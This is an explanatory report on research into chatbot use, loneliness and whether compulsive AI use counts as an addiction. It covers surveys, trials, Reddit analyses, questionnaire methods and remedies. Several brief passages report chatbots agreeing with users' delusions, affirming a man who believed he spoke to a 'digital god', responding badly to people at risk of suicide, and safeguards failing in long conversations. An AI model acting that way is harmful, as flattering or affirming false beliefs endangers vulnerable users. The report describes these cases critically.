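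Repeated surveys let researchers check which change came first. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more often for social purposes four months later. People whose social use increased also tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

The second result depends on a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn thinks this is because a general sense of connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so it is harder to change in a few months (Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). That is plausible, but the link between chatbot use and emotional isolation could also be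 a chance finding. Folk and Dunn did not plan these analyses in advance, and they urge caution.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Overall, more intense use went with higher wellbeing, but intensity covered more than hours, and the people who did well were those who took pride in their use or found it meaningful. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app mainly for companionship. People more willing to share sensitive matters with a chatbot also had lower wellbeing, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better.

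Many of these users got companionship from the app even though it wasn't their main reason for using it. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason, but about half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the chats that 244 of them donated, more than 80% of sessions focused on emotional or social support. Researchers who ask only about people's main reason for using a chatbot could therefore miss most of this use.

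The same team then went back to Character.AI users about a year after a first survey. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, had 1,182 people at the start and 439 at the end, 108 of whom had stopped using the chatbots. How intensively people had used Character.AI at the start was not directly related to their wellbeing a year later. The researchers did find an indirect link, which combines two relationships:

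- People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it intensively a year later.
- People who used it intensively a year later tended to have lower wellbeing at that time.

Multiplying the two relationships gives −0.03. By this route, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would be expected to score 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later, which is a very small difference.

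The second relationship is between use and wellbeing at the same moment, so it may not be an effect of the chatbot. People who became unhappy in the tenth month and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern. Most of the original group had also dropped out by then, mainly because they had left the website that recruited them. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of people who dropped out, but acknowledge that this can't remove every bias.

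### What Replika users wrote before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people's Reddit history instead of using questionnaires. They found 1,984 people who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. The researchers matched Replika users with people in these groups who, judging by their earlier posts, had been about equally likely to become Replika users.

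The researchers then calculated a difference in differences. Suppose the share of posts that express loneliness rises from 1% to 2% among Replika users and from 1% to 1.4% in a comparison group. The share rose by 1 percentage point among Replika users and by 0.4 in the comparison group, so the difference in differences is 0.6 percentage points. Comparing changes instead of levels removes any fixed difference between the groups, and subtracting the comparison group's change also removes the effect of anything that affected everyone on Reddit.

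| Comparison group | Extra rise in lonely language | Extra rise in suicidal language |
|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots | 0.58 points | 1.39 points |
| Users of voice assistants | 0.58 points | 0.95 points |
| Users who posted about neither | 0.44 points | 0.61 points |

Signs of depression also rose more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups. Because the first group also used chatbots, the difference probably comes from something about companion apps or the people who choose them.

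The method can't account for another change that began at about the same time as the posting. One person in the Replika forum wrote that they had been losing friends and were living on a fixed income, and asked whether the app could help with the loneliness. Their life had started to get worse before they tried Replika. Someone's first forum post may also come long after they started using the app, or when something goes wrong with it. Replika removed its erotic roleplay in February 2023, a month into the period covered by the forum data, which distressed many users. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the loss of a companion rather than the effects of using the app.

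The programs that detected suicidal language were about 90% accurate in tests. This is accurate enough to detect large shifts, but errors could account for part of a rise of one percentage point. For example, a person who has just joined a forum about relationships will write more about love, loss and being alone, and a program could misclassify some of this as a symptom.

### Which causes which?

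The evidence is most consistent for distress leading to chatbot use. In Folk and Dunn's study, people who felt isolated or disconnected later used chatbots more, whichever measure the researchers used. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier before the trial showed more signs of emotion in their conversations with ChatGPT. If lonelier people use chatbots more, heavy users would be lonelier than other people on average even if chatbots were harmless.

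The evidence that chatbot use causes distress is weaker. It comes from one of Folk and Dunn's two measures, the Reddit comparison, and the small indirect links in the Character.AI study, and each of these results has another plausible explanation. Those explanations don't apply to the randomised trials, which found no increase in loneliness but tested only short daily sessions over a few weeks.

Loneliness could increase chatbot use while chatbot use also increases loneliness. This two-way link doesn't have to grow out of control, though people often call it a spiral. Suppose one extra point of loneliness leads to a tenth of a point more chatbot use, and one extra point of use leads to a tenth of a point more loneliness. A person who becomes one point lonelier after moving to a new city would then get only a hundredth of a point lonelier through the chatbot, and the next round would add even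 less. The effect would spiral only if each round added at least as much loneliness as the one before. Folk objected to the word "spiral" for a different reason, telling 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion app users, including a man who had lost his girlfriend. He chose a celebrity character on Character.AI to take her place because its positive way of talking reminded him of her. In a survey, he would appear as a lonely man who talked to a chatbot a lot, but his loss could explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Folk and Dunn tried to account for this by asking about breakups, moves and other major events. Breakups tended to lower people's sense of connection four months later, but none of the events predicted more chatbot use. This makes such events less likely to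 explain their results, though a list of major events will miss a friendship that slowly fades.

If chatbots make people lonelier, they most likely do so by replacing time with other people. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. However, they measured time with others only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. People may also use chatbots to fill time they already spent alone. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that daily speech fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

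A chatbot can also lead to more contact with people. In another experiment by Dunn's group, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to go through with it than those who used the AI for something unrelated. In the Replika trial, chatbot users wanted company and support more than word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek people out, or it may have left them unsatisfied. The trial found no resulting change in their relationships.

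A trial with people who already use companion apps for hours a day would better distinguish these explanations. Researchers could ask a random half to cut their use for two months and measure loneliness and time with others in both halves. If heavy use mostly reflects distress, cutting it would change little and might make people feel worse. If heavy use replaces time with other people, those who cut back and have friends should see them more and become less lonely.

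### Relief now, loneliness later

People who say they feel better after talking to a chatbot are probably right. In Li's trial, students reported less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot Sam than after writing in a journal. The comparison with journaling is useful because people who start a conversation feeling low will often feel a little better half an hour later whatever they do. But after two weeks, chatting with Sam had not reduced the students' loneliness any more than journaling had.

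A good conversation with a chatbot can lift someone's mood by taking their mind off a bad day. Loneliness depends more on whether they have people to turn to, which the conversation doesn't change, so they can feel better after each one and still be lonely.

Relief can still bring a person back through negative reinforcement, which depends on how they feel in the minutes after a chat, not on how lonely they are at the end of the month. A lonely person could therefore come to rely on a chatbot that makes them feel better every night but doesn't make them less lonely over time. This didn't happen to most people in the trials. After Li's study ended, students who had texted each other were more likely to continue their chats than students who had talked to Sam.

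The chatbot, Sam, failed even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students were more likely to respond with care when they were talking to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they matter to someone else, and that a chatbot gives them no chance to look after anybody, but her trial did not test this separately. Students may also have benefited from meeting somebody they could see again on campus.

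What someone loses by talking to a chatbot therefore depends on what the conversation replaces. Li's results suggest that a student who talks to Sam instead of writing in a journal loses nothing and may feel better that evening. But if she talks to Sam instead of texting a classmate, she misses an exchange that would have made her less lonely. She might not notice, because she feels no worse than before. This could explain why chatbots look harmless when compared with word games and journals, while heavy users in the longer studies seem to do slightly worse.

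The implications for people who have nobody to text are less clear. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are reasonable to eat if you are starving and have nothing else. On that view, very isolated people have the most to gain, and she has suggested that AI companions could be valuable for some elderly people. In the first Character.AI survey, however, intense use went with the lowest wellbeing among people with few others to confide in, though these people may have been struggling most when they started. Li's results don't settle the matter either, because the students in her trial had a campus full of possible friends.

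The results also may not apply to a 14-year-old who is still learning how friendships work, because the trials and surveys recruited adults, some of them first-year students.

### Delusions and suicide

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and some have died by suicide after confiding in one. These cases are far more serious than a small change on a loneliness scale, but the studies above can't show how common they are. Even if none of the 981 people in a trial became delusional, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 3 in 1,000 of them would be about 1.2 million people.

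Chatbots have so many users that some will become psychotic or suicidal in any given month for unrelated reasons, and many of those people will have talked to a chatbot. An individual case can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion or responded badly to someone in danger, but not how often this happens or, usually, what the person would have done otherwise. The rise in suicidal language among Replika users doesn't answer these questions, because Yuan and colleagues counted words in posts, not suicide attempts or deaths.

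To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need health records for very large numbers of people, along with data on how much each person used chatbots. To study causes, they would need full conversation logs and each person's medical history to see whether the delusion or the plan appeared before the chatbot started encouraging it.

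## Is compulsive AI use an addiction?

Some people struggle to stop using chatbots, and some say it has damaged their schoolwork, sleep or relationships. Calling this an addiction requires more evidence, because the word implies a lasting disorder with a typical set of symptoms. A diagnosis can help someone get treatment, but it can also lead someone who just uses ChatGPT a lot to believe they are ill.

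Shen and colleagues, who developed the "AI Genie" explanation, make the most detailed case for calling compulsive AI use an addiction. Karen Shen told UBC News that their paper was "the first to make a strong case for AI addiction".

### What people who feel addicted describe

The team searched 14 Reddit forums devoted to AI, addiction or general advice. In each forum, a program picked the 100 posts that best matched a search phrase about chatbots and addiction, and a researcher read them. With popular comments added, this gave 794 entries. The team kept the 334 in which people described their own use as addictive.

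| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 that mentioned any symptom | Share of all 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience (the chatbot dominates thoughts and behaviour) | 109 | 55% | 33% |
| Conflict with other parts of life | 63 | 32% | 19% |
| Trouble managing emotions | 47 | 24% | 14% |
| Relapse, or failure to cut down | 45 | 23% | 13% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% | 11% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% | 8% |
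| Cognitive change, such as brain fog | 24 | 12% | 7% |

Shen and colleagues report the higher percentages, which leave out the 137 entries that mentioned no symptoms. Even these could be too low for this group, because people don't go through a checklist of symptoms when they write a post. Someone who complains about lost sleep may also have tried to quit without mentioning it.

Some entries describe serious trouble. One user reported five of Griffiths' six components of addiction at once, including relapse: "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." Doing anything else made this person's chest hurt, and only chatting with the AI relieved the stress. Two people who were trying to cut down dreamed about using a chatbot, and one woke up believing they had broken their streak of days without AI.

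The missing component was tolerance. Shen and colleagues did not find that people needed more and more time to get the same effect. A more noticeable pattern was that people opened several conversations at once, or turned to chatbots for more kinds of task and support. The researchers suggest that this broadening is a form of tolerance, and cite a study in which gamers rarely said they needed more time but did want new rewards and stories. But people also find new uses for tools that cause them no trouble, as when someone who bought a phone to make calls starts using it for maps.

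Shen and colleagues sorted the entries into three types:

- **Escapist roleplay (125 entries).** The person becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, often more than in real life. One user spent whole days entering prompts and reading the resulting stories, at the expense of schoolwork. In 22 entries, people described maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life.
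- **Pseudosocial companion (86 entries).** The person treats the chatbot as a friend, relative or partner. Of these entries that mentioned symptoms, 36% described trouble managing emotions, compared with 17% for roleplay. One user sometimes cried about spending so much time on something imaginary.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole (13 entries).** The person can't stop asking open-ended questions and may see this as productive. One user realised there was a problem after getting a bad headache and brain fog.

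The other 110 entries had no clear type. Roleplay and companionship overlap, so when an entry fitted both, the team had to agree on the main one. Only nine entries in the rabbit-hole group mentioned symptoms, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. None of the types fits a developer who can't stop prompting a coding agent very well.

Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University found similar problems among teenagers when they studied 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They had mostly started using it for emotional support or creative writing. OECD's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Causing Addiction-Like Harm Among U.S. Teens*, an AI-written summary, lists disrupted sleep, trouble at school, strained relationships and difficulty disengaging. The posts can't justify the word "causing" in that title, because a teenager already doing badly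 at school may turn to a chatbot to avoid thinking about it, and then do worse.

### What posts about addiction can show

These posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to control their chatbot use, and that this sometimes harms them. They also show which features people blame, and that roleplay can be as hard to give up as a virtual relationship. A survey that only asked companion app users about loneliness could have missed that.

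The posts don't show how common the problem is. Vasiliu cites a figure of more than 987 million chatbot users worldwide. If one in 10,000 of them felt addicted, that would be nearly 100,000 people, more than enough to account for 334 Reddit entries. The forums could look much the same if the rate were one in 100.

The symptom percentages are also hard to generalise. Anyone who writes a post about their chatbot use has been thinking about it, so salience should be common in such posts whether or not the writers are addicted. The researchers also collected only the top three comments on each post, which favours stories that other readers liked.

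The researchers' methods partly explain the match with Griffiths' model. When choosing forums and search words, they treated a post as relevant if its description of addictive use fitted standard definitions of behavioural addiction, including his. They then used his components to guide how they classified symptoms. People whose problem took another form were therefore less likely to end up in the data, though this doesn't make the descriptions false.

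Finally, no clinician examined these users. People call a television series addictive when they mean they enjoyed it, and some of the 137 people who mentioned no symptoms may have used the word the same way. Others may have had a serious problem that a clinician would have diagnosed as depression. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how users describe their own experience, and they recommend follow-up work with experts.

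### The case against the label

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers have started measuring ChatGPT addiction before showing that it exists. They accept that many people use chatbots intensively, but say that calling this an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They did not find that evidence in existing research.

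They also object to how researchers define the problem. At least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction existed by early 2025, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. Those criteria can mean something different when applied to a useful tool. Needing more heroin to get the same effect is a warning sign, but using ChatGPT for more tasks than last year may just mean that it has improved.

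Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues also note that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when they spread quickly and change daily life. They warn that if psychologists classify ordinary use as a disorder, people could receive unnecessary treatment, and governments could overregulate tools that bring many benefits.

A more recent review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about emotional bonds. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the review covered 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots. The relationships could be personally meaningful, but the studies did not establish that they were true attachments or a distinct behavioural addiction. In psychology, attachment means more than fondness. A small child attached to a parent runs to them when frightened,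 gets upset when they leave, and explores more confidently when they are near. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot every evening without depending on it in this way.

The reviewers describe involvement as a wide spectrum. This fits the Oxford trial, where many people took the time to say goodbye to their chatbot, but few would have met any definition of addiction. However, neither review rules out chatbot addiction. Twelve studies may have failed to establish a disorder because they included the wrong people or used the wrong questions.

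### Replies from researchers who see real harm

Shen and colleagues cite Ciudad-Fernández's paper and present their Reddit entries as an answer to it. The 63 entries that describe conflict are examples of negative consequences, and the 45 that describe relapse are examples of impaired control, which are two of the four things the critics asked for. The entries partly answer the critics by showing that such cases occur, but the critics asked for robust evidence, and anonymous descriptions without follow-up don't meet that standard.

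Shen and colleagues also argue that psychologists may treat healthy people if they are too quick to diagnose, and may leave people with a real problem without help if they are too slow. They cite gaming as a precedent. Researchers still argue about gaming disorder, but the World Health Organization has recognised it, and Shen and colleagues say there is broad agreement that severe cases involve real harm.

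Surveys provide some further evidence of harm. Vasiliu describes a survey of 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam, in which people who used it more compulsively had more anxiety, burnout and disturbed sleep. In another, of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 65.8% reported failed attempts to cut down, though Vasiliu doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all the students or only those classed as addicted. Unreliable internet access caused some of the students' heaviest sessions. People may use AI for hours while they have a connection, which can look like a binge.

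In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) support the addiction framework for a different reason. They cite clinical observations in which intensive chatbot use seemed to strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, rarely, to contribute to psychotic symptoms. They propose that behavioural addiction could interact with a person's existing risk of psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint rather than a study, and either compulsive use or psychosis can occur without the other. For example, a person can develop a delusion during a week of conversations and still find it easy to stop using the chatbot.

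Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much proof is needed to call compulsive AI use an addiction. Vasiliu, a psychiatrist, does not treat problematic chatbot use as an established disorder, but wants clinicians to watch for patients who have lost control, are distressed or can't function normally. This seems right, because a therapist can take a patient's loss of control seriously before anyone agrees on what to call it.

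### What the questionnaires measure

Most research on AI addiction relies on questionnaires. People read a series of statements and mark how strongly they agree, often from 1 to 5, and the researchers add up or average the answers. Vasiliu found at least seven instruments for problematic chatbot use. One of them, the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, includes the statement "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable". Isbulan and colleagues drafted a much stronger one for their scale: "Life would feel unbearable without GAI tools in my daily routine." (GAI stands for generative AI.)

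Agreeing with the first statement could be a sign of withdrawal. But an office worker with a report due in an hour would also feel anxious if ChatGPT stopped working or the printer broke. Agreement with the second statement is harder to explain by usefulness alone, though some people exaggerate on questionnaires.

Adding up the answers can hide such differences. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* quotes the five statements below from a single study. The answers shown are invented and use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first person is an accountant who uses ChatGPT all day at work and closes it at six. The second uses it less but keeps trying to quit.

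| Statement | Accountant | Person trying to quit |
|---|---|---|
| "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily" | 1 | 4 |
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | 1 | 5 |
| "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" | 4 | 3 |
| "My life is filled with conversations with ChatGPT" | 5 | 2 |
| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

Both people score 16, but only one has lost control. A researcher who looked only at total scores would treat them as equally dependent.

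Real data are consistent with this concern. When Isbulan and colleagues gave their finished scale to 803 Turkish undergraduates, daily users scored higher on all four of its parts, including the one for functional impairment. Daily use may cause problems, or students with problems may use AI more. Or some statements may mostly measure how often a person uses AI, in which case daily users would score higher even if they were doing fine.

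Researchers usually check a new scale with statistics such as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its statements. For a scale with k statements whose answers have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* (El-Sayed, Alsenany and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.924 for 22 statements, which counts as excellent. An average correlation of only about 0.36 between statements is enough to produce that alpha. With five statements and the same correlation, alpha would be about 0.73. A high alpha therefore depends partly on having many statements, and it doesn't show what they measure. Twenty-two statements about loving football could also have an alpha of 0.924 without measuring addiction.

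These scales can also be circular, like the trading questionnaires discussed earlier. Vasiliu points out that a scale built from the criteria for an existing addiction can't test whether heavy chatbot use has the same structure. One study of dependence on Replika even used seven items from a fast-food addiction scale. The widely reused Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale includes fear of becoming obsolete among its five components, but a worker could have that fear without being addicted.

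Research on social media suggests that salience and tolerance matter less than the other symptoms of addiction. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (Maurage, Billieux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 190,335 school students in 40 countries, with an average age of 13.6. In most regions, a model that separated salience and tolerance from the other symptoms fitted the answers slightly better than one that treated all the symptoms as a single problem. Salience and tolerance had almost no relationship with psychological problems, poor sleep or life satisfaction, while the other symptoms were weakly related to them.

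Billieux also co-wrote the critique of ChatGPT addiction, so this evidence doesn't come from a neutral party, and chatbots may differ from social media. But if the result also holds for chatbots, it weakens part of the Reddit evidence. Shen and colleagues most often found salience, which is the weakest indicator of harm. Conflict and relapse, the better signs of compulsive use, were much less common.

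### Why there is no reliable estimate of how common it is

A prevalence estimate depends on who answered, which scale they completed and what score counted as a problem. El-Sayed and colleagues gave their 22-statement scale to 718 nursing researchers in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, most of them women with a PhD. Participants had to have used AI tools at least three times a week for the previous three months. Those who averaged 3.4 or more out of 5 were classed as "high risk".

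The researchers chose 3.4 as the threshold because it marked off the top quarter of respondents, so about 25% of the sample was bound to be classified as high risk. If everyone in the group had used AI half as much and scored lower, the top quarter would still have been classified as high risk, with a lower threshold. The threshold is also close to the average score, which is about 3.34 based on the averages they report for individual statements from half of the sample. Someone barely above average could therefore be classified as high risk.

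El-Sayed and colleagues say that the scale is for screening and self-reflection, not diagnosis. They also accept that a high score may reflect a sensible response to pressure to publish. Someone could later quote the result as "a quarter of researchers are at high risk of AI addiction", which the study can't support.

Applying the 3.4 threshold to a new sample could give a figure other than 25%, but it would only show how that group compares with nursing researchers in two countries. To set a useful threshold, researchers would need to interview people across the range of scores, find out who had lost control and suffered as a result, and choose the score that best separated them from everyone else.

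Even a good threshold can exaggerate prevalence when a problem is rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 students have a serious problem, and a questionnaire correctly flags 18 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980, or 98 students. It would flag 116 students, or 11.6%, which is nearly six times the true rate of 2%. Only about one in six flagged students would have the problem.

Vasiliu also cites rates of AI dependence among Chinese adolescents and of addictive use among the students in Zimbabwe, but doesn't report the cut-offs used. A strict cut-off and a loose one could give very different rates from the same answers, so these figures can't be compared with each other or applied to chatbot users in general.

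### Three problems that share a name

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Francesca Maria Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers were often studying different things. The reviewers sorted the studies into three main groups: compulsive use, reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. A few studies belonged to two groups, and eight gave no clear definition.

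Compulsive use was the most common subject, with 16 studies. When Dagnino and colleagues regrouped the studies by what their questionnaires actually measured, depression was the factor studied most often in research on compulsive use. More depressed people consistently reported more problematic use. Lonelier and more socially anxious people also had higher scores.

Another nine studies were about reliance on AI for thinking. The concern is that people who hand their reasoning to a chatbot may lose skills or accept wrong answers. In one experiment, students who had been working with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding once it was taken away. This could be a serious problem for a university, but it doesn't show that the students felt any urge to use AI, since they may have used it only because they had an exam.

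Six studies were about emotional dependence, where a person feels a need for the chatbot and misses it when it is gone. People who were lonely or anxious about relationships tended to be more dependent, as did people who saw the chatbot as warm or emotionally intelligent. Emotional dependence can occur without compulsion. For example, a widower who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes every evening might be very upset to lose it, even if he never stays up late using it.

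Researchers often didn't measure the problem they set out to study. Of the six studies of emotional dependence, four used questions designed for behavioural addiction, and only one clearly used questions about emotional dependence. A headline about people "addicted" to AI companions could therefore be based on questions about time and habit.

Dagnino and colleagues argue that the addiction framework can also miss harm. Questionnaires based on gambling don't measure whether a person has come to prefer the machine to other people, because slot machines don't hold conversations or pretend to understand the player. Someone who stopped seeing friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to, but who never tried to quit or needed to use it more, would score low on most addiction scales.

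They also want researchers to distinguish healthy reliance from use that leads to real impairment, loss of control or distress. Few existing studies can make that distinction. Almost all surveyed people only once, 20 of the 37 used college or university students, and 17 took place in China. The tools they named were mainly general chatbots and companions, so the results may not apply to coding agents.

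### What a diagnosis would require

To establish that compulsive AI use is a disorder, researchers would need to find people who have lost control of their use, whose lives have suffered for a long time as a result, and whose problem isn't better explained by something else.

Loss of control is the easiest of these to recognise in an individual. The person repeatedly tries to stop or cut down and fails. The Reddit user who kept reinstalling the app and the engineer who sprinted out of the room every night to avoid starting another coding session both fit this description. Researchers could confirm such accounts with the stopping-time test suggested earlier for developers. If someone has never tried to cut down, their hours of use don't show whether they could.

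For compulsive AI use to count as an addiction, the use itself has to cause the impairment. This is the case when an employee keeps missing morning meetings after chatting until 4 a.m. Self-reports are a reasonable start, but people can blame a chatbot for problems that began before they used it, so school records, sleep trackers or a partner's account would make the evidence much stronger.

How the behavior changes over time matters because new things are often absorbing. Someone who spends every evening with a new chatbot for six weeks and then gets bored has had an intense hobby. A diagnosis of gaming disorder usually requires 12 months of symptoms. Hailey's mild difficulties developed over two years. The man with five virtual lovers had more serious difficulties, but he began to improve within days of changing how he used ChatGPT. To find out which course is typical, researchers would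 have to interview the same people several times over a year or more, including those who stop without help.

Ruling out other explanations may be the hardest part. Hailey had an anxiety disorder, and people with anxiety often seek reassurance from anyone who will give it. Roleplay users with a history of maladaptive daydreaming may have found a more vivid way to daydream. A person who codes for three nights without feeling tired could be having a manic episode, in which case their use of the coding agent is a symptom and the urgent task is to treat the mania.

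One of the few studies to follow people over time supports this concern. Vasiliu reports that Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, a semester apart. Those with more anxiety or depression in the first survey were more likely to be dependent on AI in the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or find company explained this link, while using it for fun or schoolwork did not. For many of these teenagers, heavy AI use may have been a way of coping with another problem.

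Having another condition doesn't automatically rule out an addiction, since people with gambling disorder are often depressed too. If treating a patient's depression also ends the all-night chatbot conversations, depression probably explains them. If the patient feels better but still can't stop, the chatbot use looks more like a disorder of its own.

Vasiliu has proposed four provisional features: loss of control, functional impairment, reliance on chatbots to manage emotions, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. He leaves out salience and tolerance, which fits the evidence from social media. But requiring emotional reliance would exclude some people with serious problems. A developer who never uses a coding agent for comfort could still lose his job because he can't stop prompting it.

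Even if some people meet every requirement, "AI addiction" may be too broad a name for what they have. Vasiliu notes that researchers have begun to move away from "internet addiction" towards specific activities, because gaming, shopping and pornography attract people for different reasons. The same could happen with AI. Someone who spends every night in a fictional world may have more in common with a compulsive gamer than with someone who can't stop asking factual questions, even if both use the same chatbot.

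## What helps people cut back, and what have companies and lawmakers tried?

People who want to use chatbots less have mostly worked out their own methods. In 79 of the Reddit entries that Shen and colleagues collected, the writer rated a method they had tried. The most common method, in 28 entries, was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or the account. It helped in 13 and failed in 15. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still couldn't stop.

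Deleting a chatbot app makes the next conversation slightly harder to start, but the chatbot is just as rewarding once the person reinstalls it.

Replacing the chatbot with a hobby or other outlet seemed to work better for people absorbed in roleplay. Of their 19 entries about these outlets, 18 called them helpful. The outlets included drawing, gaming, writing stories and roleplaying without AI. One person suggested hobbies that match the characters, such as trying new recipes if the characters were chefs.

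Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who mentioned it, but none of the three roleplayers who did. This makes sense, because a friend is a better substitute for an AI companion than for a fictional world. If the type of user made no difference, four successes among seven entries would all fall to the companion users about once in 35 times. But Shen and colleagues compared several methods across three types of user, so one split like this could easily be luck.

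The success rates may also reflect who tries each method more than how well it works. Most people who want to quit, including those with the worst problems, will probably think of deleting the app, whereas people who mention a new hobby may do so because it helped. Therapy, medication, monitoring and peer support have all helped with other behavioural addictions, according to research that Shen and colleagues cite, but they haven't been tested for compulsive AI use.

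### Groups modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous

Some people join Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a volunteer-run fellowship that follows the Twelve Steps of Alcoholics Anonymous. Its guide, *Recovering from AI Addiction*, recommends daily meetings, phone calls to other members, and a sponsor, a more experienced member who acts as a mentor. Meetings are free and anonymous.

Wired found that chatbot users were turning to a 12-step fellowship in large numbers but gave no figures, according to K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026). The fellowship holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week, for all kinds of technology use. One member, a Swedish woman, uses Claude throughout her eight-hour working day, then spends several more hours asking ChatGPT about her health, money and relationships. She began cancelling plans with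 friends, stopped going to the gym, and slept and ate worse. She tried to get medical help but couldn't, because AI addiction is not officially recognised as a disorder.

Members of Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous decide, with help from others, which behaviours to stop, and don't have to give up technology. Some avoid AI entirely, while others use it only when their work requires it. This flexibility suits people who need AI for their jobs, but it makes the fellowship's main evidence less relevant. The fellowship cites a review that found AA nearly always more effective than other therapies at achieving continuous abstinence from alcohol. The review can't show whether the method would help someone with a different goal, such as using Claude until five and avoiding ChatGPT afterwards.

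Michigan Public (2026) describes another peer group, for people harmed by long conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming them. One member, James, had believed he was talking to a "digital god" and said he "got dopamine from every prompt". People like him may need help with a false belief as well as a habit.

### An exercise programme for students

One remedy, exercise, does have before-and-after measurements. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, surveyed 241 students with a questionnaire scored from 16 to 80. They classed the 91 who scored 40 or more as at risk, and 32 of them completed a six-month exercise programme. The students chose a sport, such as badminton or street dance, and practised it three times a week for 90 minutes, with coaches at weekends.

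The researchers excluded two students whose records showed too little exercise. Among the other 30, the average score fell from 48.9 to 34.5, and 25 ended in the normal range. The study had no comparison group.

People chosen for their high scores usually score closer to the average the next time, even without any treatment. If the correlation between the two tests is r, the expected second score is:

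average + r × (first score − average)

The group first scored 10.9 points above the full survey's average of about 38. If the correlation between first and second scores were 0.7, the group's expected second score would be about 45.6 (38 + 0.7 × 10.9). Even with no correlation, it would be 38, so regression to the mean alone can't explain a fall to 34.5.

Other explanations are possible. The students volunteered, knew the programme's purpose, and rated themselves. They answered the questionnaire in late July and again after the end of January, and may have had different amounts of free time at those two points. The questionnaire also covered feeds that recommend content, so some students may have cut down on short videos rather than chatbots.

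The reported improvements are also unusually uniform. On the questions about learning and work, the average problem score fell by about 2.8 points, and the reported test result implies that the changes had a standard deviation of only 0.38. If scores were whole numbers, 25 students improved by exactly three points and the other five by exactly two. Thirty people doing different sports would hardly ever change by such similar amounts, so the data need checking before anyone relies on them.

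To test whether exercise reduces compulsive AI use, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of students to a sport and half to a choir that meets equally often, then compare records of their AI use. If both halves cut back equally, the benefit would probably come from spending time with others or having less free time.

### Breaks, time limits and age checks

Companies can also add break reminders, which interrupt sessions that might otherwise have no obvious end. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), recommends a reminder every two hours for all users. California requires one every three hours for minors who use companion chatbots.

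Many people with a problem would rarely see these reminders. The man with five virtual lovers spent around two hours a day with them, so he would probably never have seen a three-hour reminder. More frequent reminders would reach more people, but users might learn to dismiss them without reading them.

Some research suggests that long conversations also make delusions more likely and can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. A reminder does little to reduce these risks if the user closes it and continues the same conversation.

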